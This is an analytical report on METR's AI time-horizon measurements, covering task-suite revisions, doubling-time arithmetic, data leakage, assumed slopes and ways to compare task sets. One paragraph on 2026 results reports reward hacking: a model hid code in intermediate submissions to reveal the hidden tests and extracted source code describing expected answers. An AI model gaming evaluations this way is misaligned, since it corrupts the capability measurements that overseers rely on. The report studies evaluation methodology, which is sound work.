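A doubling time depends on the ratio between early and late horizons. GPT-5 came out 21 months after the second version of GPT-4. On the old suite, GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as the earlier model's, which is four doublings, or one every 5.2 months. On the revised suite, it was 59 times as long, which is 5.9 doublings, or one every 3.6 months (own arithmetic). If the revision had changed every horizon by the same percentage, the doubling time would have stayed the same.

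Kwa and colleagues trusted the trend more than any single horizon because they expected errors from the choice of tasks to affect most systems alike. An unusually easy set of tasks, for example, would lengthen every system's horizon. In the revision, however, the horizons of the old systems moved in the opposite direction to those of the new systems.

GPT-4's horizons may be especially sensitive to the choice of tasks because they lie between two and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks hardly get harder as they get longer. On this flat stretch of the curve, a small change in the success rate moves the 50% point a long way. On a curve with METR's average slope, by contrast, GPT-4's success rate on 8.5-minute tasks would have had to fall from 50% to 32% to shorten its horizon to 3.6 minutes (own arithmetic). The flat stretch doesn't explain GPT-5's longer horizon, which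 lies well above that range.

METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. It thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. Two other things also changed.

The set of AI systems also changed. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 systems, because some were no longer available, some would have needed different tools, and others were too weak for their time horizons to affect the trend. The seven systems in the table have both old and revised horizons, so the two trends can be compared on the same systems. A line through the old horizons gives a doubling time of 174 days, and a line through the revised ones gives 138 days (own arithmetic). This 21% fall matches the one in METR's own figures, so the change in systems doesn't explain the faster trend.

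METR also switched the software that runs the tests from Vivaria, which it had built itself, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute develops. For three systems, METR published horizons for both sets of tasks under both programs. The last row is this report's own arithmetic.

| | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
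| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | 116 minutes | 119 minutes |
| o3's horizon ÷ GPT-4o's | 10 | 13 | 19 | 24 |

The new tasks nearly doubled the ratio between the horizons of the strongest and weakest of the three models, whichever program METR used. Changing the program raised the ratio by only about a quarter. The result for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 also suggests that the tasks mattered, because its horizon fell by 35% on the new tasks even though METR ran it with the old program.

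The new doubling time lies just inside the old estimate's 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. That interval describes how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, but the two suites share 155 tasks (own arithmetic). Because most of the tasks carry over, a change this large is harder to attribute to sampling error than the interval suggests.

Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time stayed at 196 days. METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so it kept their old horizons. With those points fixed, a lower horizon for GPT-4 in the middle of the period and higher horizons for the systems at the end make the later part of the trend steeper, but don't make the overall trend much steeper.

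Horizons have grown faster since 2024 on both the old and revised suites, and the revision made that growth look faster still. The old suite gives a doubling time of 109 days since 2024, which is tenfold growth a year, while the revised suite gives 89 days, or 17-fold growth (own arithmetic). *METR Time Horizons*, an online commentary, took the revision as a sign that AI was progressing much faster than METR had estimated. It put the growth of horizons at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, but the old suite had already shown tenfold growth. METR's correction of March 2026 shortened recent horizons by up to 20%, which slows the revised trend a little.

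### Leaving out tasks that models may have seen

If the internet text used to train a language model included some of METR's tasks, the model could recall a solution instead of working it out. The tasks have had more time to get into newer models' training data, so leaked solutions would make progress look faster than it is.

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* repeats METR's analysis using only the "fully private" tasks, which nobody outside METR has seen or used, as far as METR knows. This filter removes any task whose problem is online, even if its solution isn't, and leaves 32 of the 170 tasks.

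METR extrapolated its trend and estimated that AI systems would reach a horizon of one working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. In the first version of the analysis, the contributor used only the private tasks and got mid-2039, or mid-2032 when counting only models since GPT-4o.

METR's researchers replied that the filter had removed leaked tasks but also every task shorter than a minute, because these weren't part of HCAST. This left models before GPT-4 with no successes to fit a curve to, so the trend covered two years instead of six. One of the original study's authors estimated that having fewer tasks widened the error bars by a factor of 2.3 and the shorter period widened them by another factor of three, or nearly seven altogether. In the same author's fit for 2024 and 2025 without the short tasks, the 80% interval for when models would reach a one-month horizon ran from early 2026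 to mid-2047. With so few tasks, it was hard to tell whether difficulty increased with length at all for tasks under an hour.

The short tasks are in fact private, since METR wrote them itself and hasn't published them. The contributor put them back and corrected the post, which changed the dates to mid-2030 for all models and mid-2029 for those since GPT-4o. METR's rerun with the short tasks gave a doubling time of about eight months, compared with seven in the original study. Leaked tasks therefore seem to explain little of the trend, although the error bars remain wide. Some tasks labeled "fully private" may also not be, because, as the contributor points out, METR couldn't have known if a task's author had reused its ideas elsewhere.

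Removing the short tasks without applying the privacy filter has a smaller effect. Using only HCAST and RE-Bench, with models from 2023 to 2025, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 172 days instead of 207, a difference within the margin of error. Restricting the models to those from 2024 had a larger effect than removing the short tasks, giving a doubling time of about three months.

The contributor also tried leaving out tasks whose human times METR had estimated rather than measured. This hardly changed the trend, perhaps because most of these tasks were so hard that no AI system of the time completed them. A task that every system fails has little influence on where the fitted curves cross 50%, even if its listed duration is badly wrong. Errors in the estimates have more effect on the results of systems that can complete such tasks.

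### Software problems with guessed times

Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, where horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks. Both sets contain software work that a program can score, so subject and scoring can't easily explain the twofold difference in growth rate.

The main suspected cause is the experts' estimates of how long the problems take humans, which sort the problems into four groups. Kwa and colleagues assigned every problem in a group the same duration, which was 3.9 minutes for the group under 15 minutes. They then paid people to solve four problems from that group, which took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, a geometric mean of 33. Two problems from the one-to-four-hour group took an average of 132 minutes, close to the assumed 120.

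The easiest problems took about eight times as long as their labels implied. The weaker models are the ones with much shorter time horizons on SWE-bench Verified than on METR's tasks.

| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.6 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
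| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | 18 minutes | 5.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (second version) | 29 minutes | 17 minutes |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 51 minutes |

The step from 3.9 to 120 minutes on the labels is almost five doublings, but the same step on the measured times, from 33 to 132 minutes, is only two. As a rough check, shrinking the whole time axis in this proportion would turn a doubling time of 70 days into about 170 days (own arithmetic). This correction more than removes the difference from METR's tasks. It would also make the success-duration curve about two and a half times as steep. But the correction rests on six problems, and the two shortest horizons in the table are shorter than any duration in the data.

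### Nine tests from other fields

In July 2025, METR applied the method to nine existing tests, mostly using scores that others had already published. The results describe AI systems of early 2025, so they are now mainly of historical interest as measures of ability, but they still show how much measured capability depends on the kind of task.

| Kind of task | How METR set task durations | Result |
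|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (Mock AIME) | Divided the three-hour exam among its 15 questions | Horizon doubled about every 3 months |
| Competitive programming (LiveCodeBench) | Used a rule of thumb for easy, medium and hard problems | Horizon doubled every 2 to 6 months, like other reasoning tests |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld) | Used the length of human demonstrations | Horizon 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning, but growing at a similar rate |
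| Self-driving (Tesla) | Converted distance into driving time | Horizon doubled about every 20 months |
| Questions about videos (Video-MME) | Used the length of the video | Length hardly predicted success |

Horizons for software, science questions and mathematics ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes. METR concluded that its suite wasn't an outlier, because its horizons and doubling times fell in the middle of this group.

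At a constant growth rate, the gap for computer use is equivalent to a delay. A horizon 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings behind, or almost two years at four months per doubling (own arithmetic). METR likewise describes computer use as about two years behind. Poor tools may be part of the reason. OSWorld examined 550 failures and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than three-quarters of them. An agent that can't click reliably will fail at short tasks as well as long ones. But METR doubts that this explains the poor results on WebArena, a second test of computer use, in which agents can read a web page's underlying code.

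For self-driving, METR counted an hour without the driver taking over as success at a one-hour task. It multiplied the average time between interventions by 0.69, the natural logarithm of two, to get a 50% horizon. This assumes, as Ord's constant hazard model does, that the car is equally likely to need help in every minute. The data came from volunteers, who may have switched the system on mainly where they trusted it.

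If the hazard is constant, the log-odds of success fall by about 3.2 per tenfold increase in task duration, measured at the point where success is 50%. If the horizon also doubles every 20 months, the log-odds on a given task rise by about 0.58 a year (own arithmetic). Leading models in the MIT survey gained only 0.41 a year, but their horizon doubled more than seven times as fast because their log-odds fall much more slowly as tasks get longer.

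Videos provide the closest parallel to the MIT result. On Video-MME, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If the short videos last about a minute, the slope is roughly −0.5 per tenfold increase in length (own arithmetic), which is between METR's average and the MIT figure. METR calculated that success would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes.

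Most of a long video may be irrelevant to the question, so METR tested whether the length of the relevant part matters. It ran the small model GPT-4o mini on CG-Bench, a set of 3,000 video questions in which the segments containing the answer are marked. Each doubling in the length of these segments lowered the success rate by 0.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 2.1 points to a gain of 0.3, so even the relevant length had little or no effect.

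METR suspects that a longer video doesn't require more steps, because the question about it stays about the same length. Video length is also a poor measure of human time, since a person can skip through a video. METR's definition of a long task excludes much of the length that comes only from having more material. In its explanation of time horizons, METR says that 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems aren't a 1,000-hour task, because many people could share the work, and it applies the same reasoning to searching for a detail in an enormous text. Its own tasks are meant to be hard to split between people, and such tasks are more likely to contain steps that depend on each other.

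METR also found no significant relation between the price of a job and o1's success on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs. This surprised METR because the jobs resemble the tasks in its own suite. If price reflects how long a job takes, the result suggests that the curve of success against task length can be flat even for software tasks, but price also depends on many other things.

Some of these comparisons rest on weak evidence. A METR researcher set the durations for one mathematics test by attempting 28 questions himself, and estimated the LiveCodeBench durations from his memory of preparing for job interviews. METR lengthened the human times for some tests to allow for people who failed, but didn't do this for its own suite. Researchers may also prefer to build tests in fields where AI is about to improve, so a collection of popular tests can overstate typical progress.

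### What happens when the slope is assumed

For tests with only an overall published score, METR assumed its own suite's average slope of 0.6 per doubling of duration and estimated the horizon that would produce that score. If the real slope is different, the estimated growth of the horizon is wrong.

Suppose that all tasks in a test take 20 minutes and that the best score rises from 30% to 70% in a year. With a slope of 0.6, the horizon grows from 7.5 minutes to 53 and doubles every 4.2 months. With a real slope of 1.4, it grows only from 13 minutes to 30 and doubles every 9.9 months (own arithmetic). For a test like this one, where tasks have similar lengths,

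estimated doubling time = real doubling time × 0.6 / real slope per doubling

METR found a much steeper slope than 0.6 on LiveCodeBench, which shows the effect in real data. METR assumed that easy, medium and hard problems take 8, 20 and 40 minutes, so a hard problem takes five times as long as an easy one. Scores fell so sharply from easy to hard that hard problems would have to take about 40 times as long as easy ones for the slope to match METR's own suite. This implies a slope of about 1.4 per doubling of task length, or −4.6 per tenfold increase (own arithmetic). By assuming a slope of 0.6, METR greatly overestimated the horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini, which had a high overall score.

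METR suspects that hard programming problems differ from easy ones in more than length. They may require an idea that more time wouldn't produce. If so, an effect of the kind of problem would be mistaken for an effect of its length, as in the example of two task types with flat curves.

Where the real slope is flatter than 0.6, the formula predicts that growth will instead look too slow. METR's account of GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, is confusing on this point. METR says the assumption made growth look faster there too, but then calls LiveCodeBench the opposite case.

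Assuming a slope introduces less error when a test covers a wide range of task durations, because the overall score then mainly reflects how many tasks are shorter than the horizon. On METR's suite, horizons estimated from overall scores were usually within 25% of the properly fitted ones. METR had no task-level results for the computer-use tests, so its estimates of both the horizons on those tests and their growth depend on the assumed slope.

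### Longer tasks and real research work in 2026

The revised suite soon became too easy as well. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes it as nearly saturated, with the best systems already completing almost everything in it. In May, METR added a warning that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable. When a system fails only a few tasks, the estimate depends on a handful of long ones, and the human completion times for most of those are guesses.

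Cheating makes capability estimates even more sensitive to the choice of tasks. METR (2026) found that its time horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and scored cheating attempts. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. Counting these attempts as failures gives a shorter horizon than counting them as successes, and the size of the difference depends on how many tasks allow cheating.

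METR's next set of evaluations, published in November 2026, focused on abilities that could speed up AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but the models remained weaker at judgement than at coding.

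Data from inside AI companies provide a different check because the tasks come from actual research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks without help.

| Human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The second range covers durations twice as long as the first. Between the ranges, the log-odds fell by 0.69 in March and 0.46 in October, which gives slopes of about −2.3 and −1.5 per tenfold increase in duration (own arithmetic). These are close to METR's average of −2.0 and far steeper than the MIT slope. Two neighbouring ranges give only a rough estimate. If the October rate for the longer tasks were 38% instead of 35%, the slope would be −1.1. The mix of tasks may also have changed as researchers learned what to give the agents.

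Success rates varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. On a curve with METR's average slope, a drop of that size corresponds to making a task 16 times as long (this report's calculation).

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real research tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. He blames the reliance on tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong, which excludes much of the messiness of real work.

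The levels support him. A line through OpenAI's two October figures puts the 50% horizon at about 2.2 hours (own arithmetic), whereas METR measured almost 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 at the start of the year. The growth rate is less clear. The same calculation for March gives 51 minutes, so the 50% horizon doubled about every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from 13 minutes to 16, because the curve became flatter as it moved up (own arithmetic). Both 80% figures are extrapolations far below the two-hour minimum of the data, but they show how the same results can support a claim of rapid growth at one success rate and near stagnation at another.

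## How to compare curves from different task sets

Changing the tasks can change both the slope and the growth rate, even when the AI systems and the method stay the same. To tell whether AI really does better on one kind of work than another, researchers must first remove the effect of the task mix. The simplest way is to recalculate the results as if both task sets had the same mix.

### Reweighting to a common mix

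Suppose AI success rates rise by 30 percentage points a year on checkable tasks and by 10 points on tasks that need a judge. In a set with 80% checkable tasks, overall success rises by 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26 points a year. In a set with 20% checkable tasks, it rises by 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 = 14 points. Progress looks nearly twice as fast in the mostly checkable set, although success on each type of task rises at the same rate in both sets.

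Reweighting corrects for differences in the mix of task types. An evaluator calculates the gain for each type separately, then averages the gains using the same shares for both task sets. With equal shares of checkable and judged tasks, both sets gain 20 points a year.

Evelyn Kitagawa, a demographer, published the standard way of splitting such a gap in 1955. Demographers use it, for example, to compare death rates in populations with different age structures. Applied to AI progress, it is

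gap = sum of (difference in share × average gain) + sum of (difference in gain × average share)

Each sum runs over all task types, and each average is over the two sets. The first sum is the part of the gap due to the mix of task types, and the second is the part due to differences within types. In the example, the mix accounts for 0.6 × 30 − 0.6 × 10 = 12 points, which is the whole gap.

If judged tasks instead gain 15 points a year in the mostly judged set but still gain 10 in the other, the mostly judged set gains 18 points overall and the gap shrinks to 8. The difference in task mix adds 10.5 points to the gap, and the faster progress on judged tasks subtracts 2.5 (own arithmetic).

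Reweighting corrects only for recorded characteristics. An evaluator could match METR's subject by keeping only the computing jobs in the MIT survey, which would close about 1% of the gap between the slopes (own arithmetic). But those jobs still call for written answers, while METR's tasks call for working programs. Kitagawa's formula would include the effect of this mismatch in the difference within computing, which a careless reader might mistake for a difference in capability.

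### When a type is missing

The formula works only if both task sets have a result for every task type. If tasks are divided into those scored by a program and those scored by a worker, METR's suite and the MIT survey have no type in common, so no choice of weights can make them comparable.

If a task set leaves out a type of task, that also limits what we can infer from it about work in general. Suppose a test covers 70% of the work someone cares about, and an AI system succeeds at 60% of that part. Its success rate on all the work could be from 42% to 72%, depending on how it performs on the untested 30% (own arithmetic).

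Task sets often have large gaps in coverage. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to assign tasks from 43 tests of AI agents to occupations. Together, the tests covered 56.5% of the areas of work, which matches 13 of the 23 job families (own arithmetic). The tests concentrate on computer and mathematical work, which employs only 7.6% of US workers. Management makes up 1.4% of the examples and legal work 0.3%, although most work in both fields is digital. Wang and colleagues think developers prefer fields where instructions are easy to write and results are easy to verify.

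The MIT survey's mix of jobs is much closer to that of the labour market. Computing jobs account for 9.5% of its ratings and management jobs for 10.7% (own calculation).

When a test has only a few tasks of one type, reweighting is possible but imprecise. Suppose only five of a test's 100 tasks need a judge, and the evaluator wants a mix in which 80% do. Those five tasks then get 80% of the weight, and the result is about as precise as one from eight equally weighted tasks (own arithmetic).

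The evaluator also has to choose the target mix. Wang and colleagues compare the tests with both the number of workers in each field and their total pay. Weighting by pay gives managers' work more influence, and carers' work less, than weighting by number of workers. Neither is wrong, but they can give different success rates for the same AI system.

### Why slopes can't be averaged

Reweighting works on success rates, but not on logistic slopes. Suppose that, at every duration, half of the tasks follow a curve with METR's average slope and a 50% horizon of one hour, and the other half follow the curve that Mertens and colleagues fitted to the MIT survey. I calculated all the values in the table.

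| | 1 hour | 10 hours | 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on METR-like tasks | 50% | 12% | 2% |
| Success on MIT-like tasks | 63% | 57% | 50% |
| Success on all tasks | 57% | 34% | 26% |
| Log-odds for all tasks | 0.26 | −0.65 | −1.05 |

The average of the two slopes is −1.13, but the log-odds for all tasks fall by 0.91 between one and ten hours and by only 0.40 between ten and 100 hours. At ten hours, the system already fails most METR-like tasks, so making them longer can't lower the overall success rate much further.

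The evaluator should average the success rates across task types at each duration, then fit the curve. This requires results for every type of task at every duration. A set whose short tasks are all checkable and whose long tasks all need a judge can't provide them.

### Linking tests through shared tasks or systems

Item response theory can link two tests of AI systems if some tasks appear in both tests or some systems take both. Exam boards use the same kind of overlap, in questions or students, to work out how much harder one exam is than another.

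Suppose an AI system succeeds at 50% of the tasks in test A and 12% of those in test B. Its log-odds of success are 0 on A and about −2 on B, so B is two points harder. A second system, tested only on B, scores 50%, so it is two points stronger than the first and should score about 88% on A (own arithmetic). This assumes that both tests measure the same ability and that a gain in ability raises the log-odds equally on both.

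METR's suite and the MIT survey have no tasks in common, but at least eight AI systems appear in both, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and GPT-5. These systems could link the two sets of results if both studies had tested them under the same conditions, but only METR gave them tools. If newer systems benefit more from tools, anyone using this link would mistake that advantage for a difference between the tasks.

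Changing the testing software can disturb a link even when the tasks stay the same. On the original tasks, METR's switch to Inspect shortened o3's horizon by 17% but lengthened that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 34%. Someone who linked the old results to the new ones through Claude alone would get a conversion factor 1.6 times as large as through o3 alone (own arithmetic), so it is safer to link through many systems. Part of that difference may be chance, because METR found a statistically significant change in success rates for o3 but not for Claude.

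### Epoch AI's common scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, linked 38 tests through the AI systems scored on them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, collaborated with Google DeepMind on the work and uses the same approach for its Capabilities Index. The data contain 1,324 scores for 179 systems, about a fifth of the possible pairs of system and test (own arithmetic). Ho and colleagues left out systems with scores on three tests or fewer because they help little in linking the tests.

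The model gives each system a capability C and each test a difficulty D:

log-odds of the expected score = α × (C − D)

A system whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Each test also has a factor α, which describes how quickly scores on it rise with capability. α is small for a test that contains both very easy and very hard tasks.

The units are arbitrary because doubling every C and D while halving every α would give the same predictions. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older and fairly easy test, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65, so one unit is roughly the difference between them.

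The common scale lets researchers compare systems that have never taken the same test. It can also track progress for longer than a single test can, because harder tests can measure systems that have mastered the easier ones. The method doesn't require timing people on the tasks or assume that longer tasks are harder, so it would still work for tasks like those in the MIT survey, where duration is only weakly related to difficulty.

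The scale has no meaning outside the tests. Readers can't tell from a capability of 2.65 what work a system can do, whereas a horizon of two hours gives them at least some idea. Nguyen and Fithian describe human time as an external anchor for capability, much as the Lexile Framework ties reading ability to an outside scale. In their view, Epoch gives up that anchor in order to combine so many tests.

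To make their scale easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues converted it into METR's time horizons:

horizon in minutes = exp( 3.69 × C − 4.58 )

The capability scores explain 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizons. Single tests generally did worse, with a median of 62% among the 18 that had enough systems in common with METR's data. But the formula that converts scores to horizons depends on METR's choice of tasks, because the same score corresponds to different horizons on different tasks. In the formula, one unit of capability makes a system's horizon 40 times as long. Leading systems gained about 0.69 units a year after April 2024, and MIT's doubling time of 2.7 months covers nearly the same period. On the MIT tasks, one unit would therefore make the horizon about 90 times as long (own arithmetic).

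The model can also hide a difference in the rate of progress between METR's and MIT's tasks. Log-odds rose by about 1.8 a year on METR's tasks and 0.41 a year on MIT's. If capability rose by 0.69 units a year, the model could fit both rates with an α of 2.6 for METR's tasks and 0.6 for MIT's (own arithmetic). It would then attribute the slower rise on MIT's tasks to their lower sensitivity to capability, rather than to slower progress in that area. Average scores alone cannot distinguish these two explanations.

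A single capability number also leaves out specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models do better than their overall capability predicts on the software problems of SWE-bench Verified, but worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. The scale mostly reflects progress in mathematics and reasoning because the collection of tests leans towards those subjects. How tasks are grouped into tests also matters, even when the tasks stay the same. Splitting one test into two similar halves gives its tasks about twice as much influence, because the statistical model uses each test's average score rather than results on individual tasks.

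### Family weights and the population they describe

METR has to make a similar choice about how to weight tasks within its own suite, which has 79 task families of one to 20 tasks each. If every task counted equally, METR's horizons would depend heavily on which families happened to be large.

METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. The table compares this with two alternatives that Nguyen and Fithian describe. I calculated the last column.

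| Weighting | Weight of a task in a family of n | Influence of a 16-task family compared with a single task |
|---|---|---|
| Equal tasks | 1 | 16 times |
| METR's weighting | 1/√n | 4 times |
| Equal families | 1/n | the same |

The choice of weights slightly changes what the curve predicts. If every task has equal weight, the curve predicts success on a task drawn at random from the suite, whereas if every family has equal weight, it predicts success on a task from a randomly drawn family. METR's weighting is a compromise between the two and doesn't represent any obvious population of real work. Equal weights for all tasks wouldn't represent real work either, because family size mostly reflects how many variants of a task someone wrote.

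Kwa and colleagues found that the growth of horizons over time hardly depends on how tasks are weighted. A single system's horizon can be more sensitive to the weights. METR left out its 34 public tasks, which is equivalent to giving them a weight of zero. Most horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from almost 12 hours to about seven, largely because it had done very well on the five public research-engineering problems.

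Reweighting the task families in METR's suite cannot make up for families that METR never wrote. METR considers its choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty in its time horizons, and this uncertainty is often a factor of two in either direction. After revising the suite, METR also stressed that it is important to define the distribution of tasks that the results should represent.

### A crossed design

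Researchers could run the same AI systems on METR's software tasks and MIT's occupational tasks, then have both a program and qualified judges score each piece of work wherever possible. This experiment could supply missing data, which reweighting can't do. It could also separate the effect of the tasks from the effect of the scoring, which a link can't do if each set has its own way of scoring.

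Existing studies fill three of the four cells, but with different systems, tools and tasks.

| | Scored by rule | Scored by qualified judges |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks | METR's suite, with a slope for each system | METR's studies of whether maintainers would accept AI code, without a slope |
| Occupational tasks | Not covered by the MIT survey, GDPval or the Remote Labor Index | MIT survey, with a slope; GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, without one in their main results |

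Only METR's studies of AI code apply both kinds of scoring to the same work. These studies use problems from open-source projects instead of METR's usual suite, so even the two software cells aren't directly comparable. In the judged occupational cell, the Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al.) uses complete freelance projects, which differ from MIT's short scenarios as much as they differ from METR's tasks.

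The empty cell is difficult to fill because much office work has no result that a program can check. Some of the MIT scenarios have one, including the restaurant bill. For others, researchers could write a list of specific requirements for each answer. *JobBench* (2026), which presents another test of workplace tasks, describes how PRBench uses such lists, written by experts, for legal and financial reasoning. Someone still has to decide whether an answer meets each requirement, so the scoring depends partly on rules and partly on judgement. Wang and colleagues list several tests of general digital work, such as OfficeBench and WorkArena, that might supply suitable tasks.

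For a fair comparison, each system would need the same tools, time and answer length on both sets. The researchers would have to time people on a sample of tasks from each set, because a difference between measured and guessed durations could otherwise look like a difference between tasks. The judges shouldn't know the program's verdict, and at least two of them should rate each answer so that the researchers can estimate judging errors.

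If METR's curve became nearly flat when judges scored the same software work, scoring would explain most of the gap. If it stayed steep, and the occupational curve stayed flat when scored by a rule, the tasks would have to explain the gap. The scoring comparison should include only work that both a program and judges have scored. Otherwise, the program would score mainly tasks that can be checked automatically, and the two scoring methods would again be applied to different mixes of tasks. This design also wouldn't show which feature of the tasks matters. To find out, researchers would have to vary one feature at a time, for example by withholding some of the information in the MIT scenarios.

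The experiment could be much smaller than the MIT survey. The survey's legal job family has 600 ratings and a standard error of 0.20 for its slope. A cell of that size could easily distinguish a slope of −0.27 from −2.0, but not from −0.5. The computing family has 5,755 ratings and a standard error of 0.06. Two cells of that size could probably distinguish −0.27 from −0.5 (own arithmetic).
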